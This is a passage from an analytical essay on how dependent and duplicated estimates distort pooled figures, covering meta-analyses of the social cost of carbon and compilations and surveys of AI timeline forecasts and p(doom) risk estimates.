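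Even a large author effect moves the average only in proportion to the author's weight. Tol wrote or co-wrote 43 of the 446 papers in the 2025 database, or just under 10%. If papers count equally and his estimates average $196/tC less than the others, removing all his papers would raise the mean by about $19/tC. This figure is rough because the share and the difference come from different versions of the database. By comparison, a one-point change in the pure rate of time preference used in every paper would move the average by roughly $112/tC.

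### Many estimates from few studies of damage

The social cost of carbon depends on an estimate of total climate damage, and economists have produced few of those. *The Economic Impact of Climate Change* (Tol, 2008) points out that the 211 estimates of the social cost of carbon then available rested on only nine estimates of total damage. Economists had combined the same nine with different discount rates, emissions paths, populations and ways of adding up losses across rich and poor countries.

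Tol divides the researchers who estimated climate damage into two groups. Nordhaus and Robert Mendelsohn were colleagues at Yale. Samuel Fankhauser, David Maddison and Tol had all worked with David Pearce at University College London and with one another, and Katrin Rehdanz had been a student of Maddison and Tol. Hope's damage figures were averages of earlier ones by Fankhauser and Tol. The Stern Review, an influential 2006 report for the British government, then adopted Hope's work. Weighting authors equally would give Fankhauser, Tol, Hope and Stern the same weight, although Hope and Stern took their damage figures from Fankhauser and Tol.

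Estimates based on the same damage figures can still differ widely. The Stern Review used Hope's model with a low discount rate, which raises the result, and its estimate was an outlier compared with earlier ones from that model. A spread of estimates can therefore look like healthy disagreement about climate change when much of it reflects different views on how to value the future. If the shared damage figures are too low, every estimate based on them will be too low for its discount rate.

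Tol, by contrast, treats the collection as the whole population of published estimates and the calculation as a count of uncertain votes. On this interpretation, dependence is not a problem, and a repeated estimate raises confidence in the original. This works as a description of what economists have published, but it is harder to defend as a guide to the true cost, because an economist who copies an input from another adds little or no evidence about that input.

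### The compiler as contributor

Tol collects and weights the estimates, and is also one of the largest contributors to the literature. He has called the researchers a "small and close-knit community". In the 2008 review he describes himself as an insider, argues that the field suffers from tunnel vision, and says a few people dominate it because they lack challengers.

Frank Ackerman and Elizabeth Stanton warned in 2010 that Tol's 2008 meta-analysis could be biased because about half of its estimates came from his own papers, and his estimates tend to be low. *Few and Not So Far Between* (Howard and Sterner, 2017) repeats this concern and finds the same pattern elsewhere. Nordhaus's 2013 meta-analysis of climate damage used 13 studies, of which five were his own and four came from the other two leading modellers.

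Tol's later conclusions don't obviously favour his own low estimates. He reports that the social cost of carbon is large and has risen, and *Meta-emulation* (Tol, 2025) finds that the literature's assumptions make its estimates too low. He also publishes the data, so anyone can apply other weights. But he still has discretion in judging which estimates each author prefers, including in papers he wrote himself. A second person could independently code a sample of the papers to show how much his judgment affects the results.

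### Howard and Sterner: removing repeated estimates

Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner analysed total climate damage instead of the social cost of carbon. They began with 49 estimates from 41 studies, ten of them by Nordhaus. They excluded six for reasons such as an arbitrary cap on damage, then searched the remaining 43 for duplicates.

Howard and Sterner counted an estimate as a duplicate if the same author had published a newer one with the same method, or if it drew on others already in the collection. This rule is stricter than keeping one estimate per study, because it also accounts for updates and borrowing across studies, but looser than keeping one per author, because an author who uses two methods can keep two estimates. It removed 17 estimates and left 26 from 20 studies.

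The average damage rose from 6.3% of GDP to 9.5%, which implies that the 17 discarded estimates averaged only about 1.4%. These averages mix different amounts of warming, from about 1 °C to 12 °C, so Howard and Sterner used regressions to compare like with like. They assumed that damage rises with the square of warming:

damage (% of GDP) = a × (warming in °C)².

In Nordhaus's 2013 analysis, *a* was 0.2136, which gives damage of 1.9% of GDP at 3 °C. Howard and Sterner also controlled for whether a study included catastrophes, effects on productivity and losses outside markets, such as harm to health or nature. They gave less weight to estimates for higher temperatures and clustered standard errors by model. In their preferred sample, which excludes warming above 4 °C, removing the duplicates almost doubled *a* and widened the standard errors. The extra damage from catastrophes was no longer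 statistically significant, so the repeated estimates had made the evidence look more precise than it was.

They then put their preferred damage function into DICE, Nordhaus's model. The social cost of carbon for 2015 was three to four times as high, or four to five times with catastrophes included. Removing duplicates explains only part of this increase, since the new function also reflects a larger collection, corrected errors and additional controls.

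Howard and Sterner's preferred regression has only 21 observations, and the result depends on which estimates are included. When they added estimates for warming above 4 °C, they could no longer reject the hypothesis that duplicates made no difference. Discarding duplicates also requires judgement. A newer estimate may draw on new evidence or merely adjust an old figure, and a study that cites an earlier estimate may have good independent reasons for accepting it, in which case discarding the study loses information. Giving related estimates partial weight would avoid having to either keep or discard each one, but someone would still have to decide how closely they are related.

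### Nordhaus and Moffat: weights by judgement

Nordhaus and Andrew Moffat published *A Survey of Global Impacts of Climate Change* in the same year, also using regression to combine damage studies. They kept related estimates but reduced their weight. According to Tol's *A meta analysis of the total economic impact of climate change*, they gave less weight to older studies, estimates that repeated earlier ones and methods they considered uninformative. Their preferred estimate was damage of about 2% of income at 3 °C of warming, close to Nordhaus's 2013 figure and far below Howard and Sterner's.

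Graded weights suit this literature better than a strict division into originals and duplicates, because most studies combine borrowed and new work. But the weights also reflect a judgement about which methods are credible. If a method tends to give higher damage estimates than others, giving it a low score lowers the combined estimate. Nordhaus was scoring a literature that he had helped to found and that contained many of his own estimates. His involvement doesn't make the scores wrong, but the conclusion would be easier to trust with independent scorers or with results for several sets of scores.

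Both teams tried to limit repetition, so neglecting dependence cannot explain the whole gap between their results. Howard and Sterner returned to the gap in *Between Two Worlds* (2022), attributing it in the subtitle to methodological and subjective differences. Nordhaus used both damage functions in the published version of his Nobel lecture to illustrate the uncertainty. In workshop slides, Howard (2026) notes that the disparities remain after updates by Tol and by Nordhaus and Lint Barrage. The choice of damage function matters in practice because the US Environmental Protection Agency used Howard and Sterner's work in its 2023 estimates of the social cost of greenhouse gases.

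### Moore and colleagues: weights from a survey

In *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon* (2024), Frances Moore, Moritz Drupp and colleagues tried to correct for what economists choose to model. Simple models are easier to build, so they make up much of the literature, even if most experts think a realistic model should include more. For example, many published models assume that warming reduces output in a given year but doesn't slow later growth.

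Moore's team collected 1,823 estimates from 147 papers and surveyed researchers who had published such papers about which model structures and discount rates were appropriate. They trained a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the social cost of carbon from a model's features. They then generated a new distribution in which those features appear as often as the experts thought they should. Its mean is $283 per tonne of carbon dioxide, or about $1,040/tC. In Tol's database, the studies the team used average $367/tC, or about $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The two averages also differ in details such as the year of emission and the treatment of extreme values, but the reweighting clearly raised the result a great deal.

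In one respect, the survey comes closer to weighting authors equally than anything in Tol's scheme, because a respondent with forty papers has one set of answers, just like a respondent with one. But the survey counts opinions instead of publications, and opinions can be dependent too. The respondents belong to the research community that wrote the papers, and may share its blind spots. People who build a model with a new feature probably also believe that the feature matters, and they may be keener than others to answer a survey about it.

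Tol objects that the sample omits books and reports as well as many papers that were too old or too new. He also doubts the method, a random forest, which predicts by averaging similar cases and so works well within the range of published models but poorly outside it. Some combinations of features that experts favour occur in very few papers, and he considers some of these groups too small. He adds that the stochastic models Moore's team favours, which build random shocks into the calculation, tend to be badly calibrated.

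Tol's alternative also replaces the literature's assumptions with outside evidence, but it changes only a few of them and uses regression to predict the effect. The median social cost of carbon rises by $21/tC with the time preferences of experts in one survey, by $56/tC with those in a second, smaller survey, and by $90/tC with those implied by a meta-analysis of experiments on how people discount the future. Tol therefore agrees with Moore's team that the literature's assumptions about time preference make its estimates too low. Moore's team found a much larger increase, but it depends on model features that Tol thinks have too few published estimates to measure their effect with confidence.

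## Collections of published AI predictions and risk estimates

The best-known collection of dates for human-level AI has 95 entries, compared with more than 14,000 in Tol's database. Many of the AI predictions are remarks rather than model results, and the people who made them rarely specified what they were predicting. Whoever compiles them has to decide what each remark means and whether it repeats another, and these decisions can matter more than the weights.

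### The 95 predictions

The Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for predictions about AI. They found 257, going back to 1950. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the 95 that gave a date for a machine with cognitive abilities comparable to a human's.

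Armstrong reduced each prediction to one date. He took the midpoint of a range, or the year to which the predictor gave a 50% chance. If an entry summarised several experts' opinions, he used the median expert's date. If someone predicted only superintelligence, or only partial AI, he used that date unchanged.

Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions contradicted one another and looked no different from non-expert ones. They counted 62 predictions as expert, and 21 of these (34%) placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, compared with 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%).

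The average of the 95 dates mixes statements from six decades, so it is not a forecast. Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012. To get a forecast, an analyst would have had to drop those, then ask whether the people who made the others still believed them.

### A misread column

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the comparison between experts and non-experts to a spreadsheet error. The data set had no column for expertise. Eight columns recorded how each person arrived at a date, and Armstrong and Sotala apparently misread the "expert authority" column as a list of experts. That label covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts, but not experts who used a model or an argument. It applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, the same numbers as in the 2012 paper. Armstrong and Sotala agree that they made a mistake.

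Repeated entries made the two groups look even more alike. Rodney Brooks, I. J. Good, Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and Jürgen Schmidhuber each appeared in both groups because at least one of their statements had the label and another did not. Grace estimated that these repeats made up a little over 10% of the data, so they contributed to the false result but did not cause most of it.

Armstrong then compared four groups that Grace and her colleagues had defined by occupation. One group, AGI researchers, works specifically on artificial general intelligence.

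| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups clearly differ in this sample, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The original finding was corrected, but Sarma and colleagues repeated it in 2026 without mentioning the error.

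### From 95 entries to 65

Grace's research group, AI Impacts, also edited the data set. The group's *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* lists five main kinds of removal, which may not all move the mean in the same direction.

| Removed entries | Reason for removal | Probable effect on the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of large surveys | A survey median is a different kind of evidence from one person's statement | Earlier, if the surveys gave later dates |
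| Copies of one prediction from several sources | One statement would count more than once | Depends on the date |
| Predictions by one person less than ten years apart | One view would count more than once | Depends on the person's view |
| Entries from biased collection | The sampling seemed likely to record only early dates | Later |
| Predictions about something other than general AI | They concern a different event | Later, if narrower abilities arrive sooner |

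AI Impacts may have removed a few more entries for similar reasons. It also added predictions missing from the original collection and corrected typing errors. The number of predictions fell from 95 to 65, the mean date moved from 2040 to 2046, and the median stayed at 2030. These figures reflect all the changes together, so they don't show how much of the six-year shift in the mean came from removing duplicates. The spreadsheet lists the deleted entries, with reasons for most of them, and another analyst could use it to separate the effects.

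The deleted dates seem to have been typical. If AI Impacts had only removed entries, the 30 missing dates would have averaged 2027, which is close to the median. Removing such dates raises the mean because a few people gave very distant ones. Seven of the original predictions were for after 2100, and any that remain now have a weight of 1/65 instead of 1/95. A single addition could have had the same effect, since adding one prediction of 2430 to 64 dates averaging 2040 would also give a mean of 2046.

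Extreme dates hardly affect the median. It stays at 2030 if the editing removes about as many earlier dates as later ones, or if enough people named 2030 itself. Nobody's share of the MIRI data was close to author A's 60% in the invented example, so removing repeats was less likely to move the median far.

How a compiler interprets the statements can matter more than removing duplicates. AI Impacts also recorded the earliest date at which each statement implied that AI was more likely than not. In the edited data, these dates have a median of 2037 and a mean of 2067, 21 years later than the mean of Armstrong's dates for the same collection. This method assigns a date of 3000 to someone who says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000, even if they expect it much sooner. Armstrong's method, in turn, can put "within about 100 years" 50 years earlier than "in about 100 years", even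 though the two speakers probably mean much the same.

Entering a survey as one prediction gives its hundreds of respondents the same combined weight as one person, while Kurzweil gets additional weight each time he repeats his view. Giving every respondent a separate entry would let one large survey outweigh all the other predictions. AI Impacts avoided this choice by removing the surveys and analysing them separately.

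### Staff judgement as weights

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, reviewed ten forecasts of general or transformative AI, including a Metaculus forecast from October 2022. Transformative AI means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Five forecasts came from explicit models and five from the judgement of individuals or groups. Eight staff members weighted the model-based forecasts by how likely they thought each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate, and the judgement-based forecasts by how far they trusted the forecasters' probabilities.

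| Forecast | Type | Chance of AI by 2050 | Average staff weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (Ajeya Cotra) | Model | 47% | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors (Tom Davidson) | Model | 11% | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions | Model | 8% | 0.16 |
| Insights | Model | 8% | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation | Model | 25% | 0.03 |
| Samotsvety, a forecasting team | Judgement | 60% | 0.40 |
| Metaculus, a forecasting platform | Judgement | 63% | 0.23 |
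| Ajeya Cotra | Judgement | 60% | 0.17 |
| Holden Karnofsky | Judgement | 44% | 0.12 |
| AI Impacts survey | Judgement | 40% | 0.08 |

Cotra's model uses the human brain and evolution to estimate how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI, then projects when someone could afford it. Davidson's model treats past AI research as a series of failed attempts and estimates the chance that a later attempt will succeed.

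Epoch AI interpreted each model's weight as the probability that its assumptions hold, so it multiplied each model's forecast by its weight and added the results. This gave a 27% chance by 2050. The rounded figures in the table give 29%, and equal weights would give 20%. Individual staff members' weights give results from 16% to 41%. The pooled figure depends heavily on Cotra's model, which is the work of one person, and falls to 11% if that model is removed and the other weights are scaled up to fill the gap.

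The judgement-based forecasts are less sensitive to weighting. Epoch AI's weighted average of their log odds gave 57% by 2050, and equal weights would give 53%. Samotsvety's eight forecasters have five times the weight of the survey's 738 respondents. Epoch AI's staff had more confidence in Samotsvety's record, and the survey's response rate was only 17%.

A forecast's weight should depend on its overlap with other forecasts as well as its reliability. Under Winkler's formula for dependent experts, a reliable forecast should get less weight if its errors closely resemble those of others in the collection. Epoch AI asked its staff about reliability but not about overlap. Staff who gave more weight to Cotra's model also tended to give more weight to her personal forecast, with a correlation of about 0.6 across the eight people.

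### Overlap among the ten forecasts

Epoch AI did not publish a count of the links between its ten entries. The count below is our own, based on Epoch AI's descriptions and the affiliations listed in Sarma and colleagues.

| Shared feature | Entries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Cotra's model and her personal forecast | 2 |
| Organisation (Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker) | Both of Cotra's, Davidson's and Karnofsky's | 4 |
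| Underlying model (biological anchors) | Both of Cotra's, and possibly Karnofsky's | 2 or 3 |
| Pool of forecasters | Metaculus and Samotsvety | 2 |

Six of the ten entries have at least one of these links. These six account for 78% of the weight among the models and 92% among the judgement-based forecasts.

Some links are much stronger than others. Cotra derived her personal forecast from her own model. Karnofsky drew on several of the models in the review. Samotsvety chose its members partly for their success on Metaculus, but they made separate forecasts. Cotra and Davidson both worked at Open Philanthropy and may share assumptions, yet their models give 47% and 11% by 2050. Treating everyone there as a single source would hide this disagreement.

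Epoch AI put Cotra's two forecasts, one from her model and one from her own judgement, in separate averages, so neither average counts her twice. The forecasters' judgement tends to agree with her model more than with Davidson's, but this agreement is not entirely independent support for her model because her own judgement is included.

In the judgement-based average, overlap has little effect on the central figure. Removing both Cotra and Karnofsky raises the probability for 2050 from 57% to 59%. Giving equal weight to three groups (Cotra with Karnofsky, Metaculus with Samotsvety, and the survey) lowers it to 51%.

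### Dependence between methods

Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers against averaging forecasts as if each were an independent data point. They describe forecasting from computing power as a young field with few independent modellers, and warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so their errors can be correlated. They also caution against counting investment as independent confirmation, because the companies that spend the most on AI often make the boldest predictions about it.

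However, the summary of the same report describes surveys, prediction markets and models as independent approaches, and therefore treats their common shift towards earlier dates as a stronger signal. The warnings are more convincing, because although the methods process opinions differently, the people behind them can read the same models and watch the same AI releases. A large factor in Samotsvety's move to earlier dates was its members' shift from historical base rates towards models of current AI progress. A common shift may be the right response to new evidence, but it does not count as three independent signals if all three groups are responding to the same evidence.

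### Lists of personal probabilities

People have also compiled lists of individuals' probabilities that AI will cause a catastrophe, often informally called *p(doom)*. These figures are harder to check than those for most other hazards. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 numerical claims about 13 threats to civilisation or human survival. Studies of asteroids and pandemics could use historical records or models, but every source on AI relied at least partly on subjective opinion. One survey from 2008 supplied five of the numbered sources, so the number of claims also overstates the number of separate works.

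Michael Aird, then a researcher at Convergence Analysis, put the studies from that review into a public spreadsheet with estimates from elsewhere, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Aird warned that the estimates were "unlikely to be very independent", because many of the people who made them had probably seen one another's figures and talked at length. Lists also overlap, since some entries in *xrisk questions*, a data file of forecasts, come from Aird's spreadsheet. An analyst who merged several lists would have to trace each figure back to the original statement to avoid counting it more than once.

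The campaign group PauseAI keeps one of the better-known lists, PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, matched nine of its figures to scenarios of their own, using

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives, p₂ that it then takes over important decisions, p₃ that its goals conflict with human welfare, and p₄ that its goals are good at first but nobody can correct them later. Setting all four to 0.5 gives 19%, close to the 20% listed for the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Values of 1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 give 20%, within the 10–25% listed for Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Growiec and Prettner stress that these inputs are their own illustrations. Their main results concern how much risk a society should accept for faster growth and how much it should pay to avoid that risk. These results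 do not depend on the list being representative.

An average of the nine figures would depend heavily on how it counted the panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. The panel's figure is 0.38%. The others are above 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, above 80% for Dan Hendrycks, 70% for Daniel Kokotajlo, 50% for Geoffrey Hinton, 20% for Bengio, 10–25% for Amodei, 10–20% for Elon Musk and below 0.01% for Yann LeCun. With the panel counted once, the mean is 39% and the median 20%, using the midpoints of ranges and the limits where the list gives only a limit. If the panel had 80 members and each were counted separately at 0.38%, the mean would be 4%.

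### Selection by fame

Each of the eight named people in that set has one figure, so weighting authors equally would not change their relative influence. The bias arises earlier, when the compiler decides whom to include. To get on such a list, a person must state a number publicly, and a compiler must notice it and think readers will care. PauseAI's list includes Vitalik Buterin, founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, with a note that his figure refers specifically to an AI takeover. A French version, Pause IA's *Classement p(doom) des scientifiques*, includes a co-founder of the video site Twitch and the founder of PauseAI, and lists the average view of 44 AI safety researchers on a single line.

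Beard and colleagues observe that the media and policymakers respond well to a number from a celebrity or prominent academic. People often seem more willing to accept one well-known person's judgement than a collective judgement that includes it. Beard and colleagues add that overconfidence and confirmation bias are especially troublesome when people's names are attached to a number.

A list of famous people's risk estimates may exaggerate disagreement without greatly changing the mean, because Yudkowsky's near-certainty and LeCun's near-zero are both more quotable than a probability of 5%. For dates, there is some evidence that volunteered predictions are earlier than survey answers. AI Impacts compared volunteered predictions with seven surveys of roughly similar people. About half of the surveys gave later dates, and the others gave roughly similar ones. One survey's median was 2085, compared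 with 2062 for comparable public statements, while another survey gave a date two years earlier than the statements did. AI Impacts put the typical difference at around a decade and suggested that people with surprising views are keener to publicise them. The comparison is rough, because the groups were small and one set of interviews counted as both a survey and a source of public statements.

A compiler can limit this selection by defining the population, such as everyone who published at a particular conference, before collecting any figures. Surveys do this, but their results still depend on who replies.

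### Different outcomes and deadlines

The figures on these lists are often estimates of different things. PauseAI notes that people use different definitions of doom and often give no time limit. Another list, by AI Impacts, gives the outcome and deadline for each entry. Existential catastrophe here means the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or otherwise.

| Person and year | Outcome | Deadline | Probability |
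|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Carlsmith, 2022 | Existential catastrophe from advanced, planning AI | 2070 | Over 10% |
| Nate Soares, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from advanced, planning AI | 2070 | 77% |
| Toby Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 2120 | 10% |
| Toby Ord, 2020 | Humanity does not survive in control of its future, if AI surpasses it this century | None | 20% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2022 | AI kills everyone | None | About 100% |

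Only Carlsmith and Soares clearly give probabilities for the same event by the same date. Ord's two figures, 10% overall and 20% if AI surpasses humans this century, are roughly consistent if AI has about an even chance of doing so. Averaging them would give 15%, which measures neither risk, and would count Ord twice.

Ord's 10% covers a hundred years, a much longer period than Carlsmith's "over 10%" by 2070. If the yearly risk were constant, Ord's figure would mean about 5% by 2070, but that assumption is doubtful because much of the danger may come soon after powerful AI arrives. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* points out that one survey's 10% has no date attached, so it can't be converted to a yearly risk.

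### Replacing old statements

In a pooled forecast, a person's newest answer to a question should normally replace the older ones, since it reflects the evidence behind them. Epoch AI did this when it replaced Samotsvety's original dates with the team's updated ones, which were much earlier.

Old forecasts often continue to be cited. Growiec and Prettner cite 2027 as an arrival date from a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and co-authors, but Sarma and colleagues report that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast to about 2030 by late 2025. Growiec and Prettner also give 2040 as the date from Cotra's biological anchors model. Epoch AI lists 2040 as her later personal forecast and 2052 as the model's median. Cotra had changed her inputs and loosened her definition of transformative AI, so the 12-year difference only partly reflects a change of mind about the same event.

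Replacing an expert's older estimate with a newer one is less straightforward when the question changes. Pause IA reports that Hinton previously gave a 10% risk of existential catastrophe and later a roughly 50% chance of a favourable outcome for humanity. The later figure does not necessarily mean that he now puts existential catastrophe at 50%, because an outcome can be unfavourable without being an existential catastrophe. A compiler should keep the two definitions separate and not treat the second figure as an update of the first.

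When an expert answers the same question twice, a change may reflect noise instead of learning. Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall asked experts about future sea-level rise twice, two years apart, without letting them refer to their first answers. Beard and colleagues point out that a changed answer could mean either that the expert had little evidence at first or that they had learned something. If the changes are independent noise around a settled opinion, averaging the two answers halves the variance of that noise, but if the expert has learned something, the latest answer is better. A stated reason for the change helps to tell which is more likely.

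AI Impacts removed repeat predictions that the same person made less than ten years apart, but allowed one person to have several over a longer period. This rule is better suited to a history of how predictions have changed than to a current forecast.

Updating only some entries can also distort a list. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date on Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. If a list contains statements from both years, part of the apparent disagreement between people only reflects when they spoke. A compiler could exclude everyone who has said nothing since a cut-off date, but that would again favour famous people, because journalists keep asking them for new numbers.

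## Surveys and forecasting panels on AI timelines and risk

A survey avoids most of the bias towards famous people because its organisers choose a population before collecting answers and count each respondent once. But one team usually decides whom to invite, writes the questions and turns the answers into a single date or probability, and the same team often runs the next survey. In surveys about AI, these decisions can move the result by decades, while removing any one respondent would hardly change it.

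### Four groups in an early survey

The choice of whom to invite already mattered in a 2012–2013 survey by Müller and Bostrom (2016), *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They asked four groups when there would be a 50% chance of a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is a lower bar than the definition of HLMI in later surveys. They also asked how likely such machines were to lead to an existential catastrophe in the long run.

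| Group | Invited | Answers | Median date | Mean date | Mean risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 2048 | 2092 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 111 | 72 | 2040 | 2073 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 2050 | 2097 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 2050 | 2072 | 8% |
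| All | 549 | 170 | 2040 | 2081 | 18% |

In Müller and Bostrom's survey, people from the AGI conferences received 20% of the invitations but gave 42% of the answers. Their median forecast was 2040, the same as the median for all respondents, while the other three groups had medians of 2048 to 2050. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences from which the two groups with the highest response rates were drawn, so many people in those groups knew who was asking. By contrast, only one in ten members of the Greek association replied.

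Weighting the groups differently would change the mean risk more than the mean date. Equal weight for each group gives a mean date of about 2084, and weights proportional to the number of people invited give 2087, both close to the pooled 2081. The same weights lower the mean risk from 18% to 14% and 12%, respectively. The mean risk is sensitive to the weights because the AGI group gave the highest risk and had the most answers.

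Müller and Bostrom sent one questionnaire to anyone who belonged to two groups but entered the answer under both, so the survey's 170 answers came from fewer than 170 people. They also excluded "never" answers from the averages. There were seven of these for the question about a 50% chance and 28 for the one about a 90% chance, so the published dates describe only respondents who expected the probability of such machines to reach that level at some point.

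People who reject the question may not answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a prominent critic of AI research, refused and called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 other non-respondents to reply and got three answers, too few to show whether non-respondents' opinions differed from those of respondents.

A 2009 poll covered 21 people at an AGI conference, and a 2011 poll, which Bostrom co-wrote, covered 35 people at another meeting. Müller and Bostrom mention significant overlap between the two groups. A meta-analysis that included both polls and Müller and Bostrom's own survey would therefore count some of the same people, and much of the same community, more than once.

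### Three rounds of the AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare three rounds of the survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

| Round | Publication venues | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Median probability of an extremely bad outcome |
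|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 5% |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |

Under this design, someone with ten papers gets one invitation, so prolific authors have no advantage, but large laboratories still do. AI Impacts wrote to every author it could reach, so a paper with twelve authors could lead to twelve invitations for people who share a supervisor and a method. The published confidence intervals treat their answers as independent.

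Those intervals narrowed in 2023, but only because the sample was larger. Grace and colleagues point out that respondents were no closer to agreement.

The three rounds are also closely related. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace led all of them and a 2024 round whose results are listed as "coming soon". The questions stayed almost identical, and 58% of the 2023 respondents had published at one of the two original venues. The rounds are therefore useful for tracking change but provide poor separate evidence. Averaging their HLMI dates gives 2056, which mixes opinions from before and after the release of ChatGPT. An analyst who wants a current forecast should use only the newest round.

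A survey's results can depend on who responds as well as who is invited. The response rate in 2023 was 15%. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the same paper, found that respondents from this group expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. A representative sample would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier date. Sarma and colleagues suggest that such surveys may also overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

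Critics suspect that people worried about AI risk were more likely to take part in the survey. AI Impacts agrees that this is probably true of AI safety researchers but argues that there were too few of them to affect the results. The invitation did not mention risk, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. The most convincing evidence against this bias is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment.

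That comparison makes it unlikely that people already deeply worried about AI produced the 5%, though it can't rule out every difference between respondents and the 85% who didn't respond. The argument also concerns risk more than dates. The invitations linked to earlier rounds, and AI Impacts defends the links by noting that the linked pages did not emphasise extinction. But the abstract of the 2016 paper was entirely about timelines, so a respondent who followed that link could have read earlier forecasts before making a new one.

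### The effect of question wording

AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to different versions of some questions. The groups were therefore alike on average, so a large gap between their answers must come mainly from the wording.

The AI Impacts survey asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in two ways. Half of the respondents saw three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to become that likely. The other half saw three time periods and estimated the probability of HLMI within each. In 2023, the first group's answers put the date with a 50% chance of HLMI at 2040, and the second group's put it at 2057. AI Impacts weights the two versions equally to get its published estimate of 2047. The 17-year gap between the versions is larger than the 13-year shift in the published estimate between the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

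There was a larger gap, of 69 years, between the 2023 forecasts for HLMI, which is defined by tasks, and for full automation of labour, which applies the same test to occupations. The two should arrive at about the same time, because occupations consist of tasks. Before answering, respondents to the occupations question considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues do not know which of these differences matters. When they instead asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human level and extrapolated, the median was 19 years.

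The risk question had three versions, for which Grace and colleagues report these results:

| What AI might do | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause human extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Cause it through humans' inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Loss of control is one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Yet the group that read about loss of control gave higher estimates, as did a smaller group in 2022. Naming a specific cause may make the outcome easier to imagine.

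Examples of other risks can have a much stronger effect. In a 2023 experiment, college graduates read the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents meant such tiny numbers, since someone who thinks the risk is one in a million and rounds to a whole percentage would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. It also notes that researchers who have thought most about the subject give similar or somewhat higher figures. Both replies are reasonable, but such a large change with the format of the question shows that many people have no settled opinion on the risk.

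Wording therefore influences every answer in a survey. Adding respondents or weighting them equally doesn't reduce this effect. Another survey with the same question would repeat it, so agreement between the two would be little evidence that the wording was neutral.

### From individual answers to one curve

Each respondent to the AI Impacts survey gives three points, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's points to estimate their probability for every year, then averages the curves year by year. The averaged curve reaches 50% in 2047, and it could do so even if no respondent's own curve reached 50% in that year.

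*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tested how much the choice of fitted curve affects the combined forecast. AI Impacts had fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's answers. This type of curve has two adjustable parameters, so it generally can't pass through three points, and more than 15% of the fits were very poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve implied 99.98%. Using more flexible curves that passed through every point hardly changed the combined result.

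The method of averaging matters more. Suppose three people put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 2%, 10% and 90%. The mean is 34% and the median is 10%. For 2080 they give 20%, 90% and 99%, so the mean is 70% and the median is 90%. The median starts lower and ends higher because it ignores how far the minority is from everyone else, whereas a few people confident that HLMI will come soon can raise the mean early on and a few sceptics can lower it later. Adamczewski found this pattern for every milestone he examined. With the original method, the curve for full automation of labour does not reach 80% until 2843.

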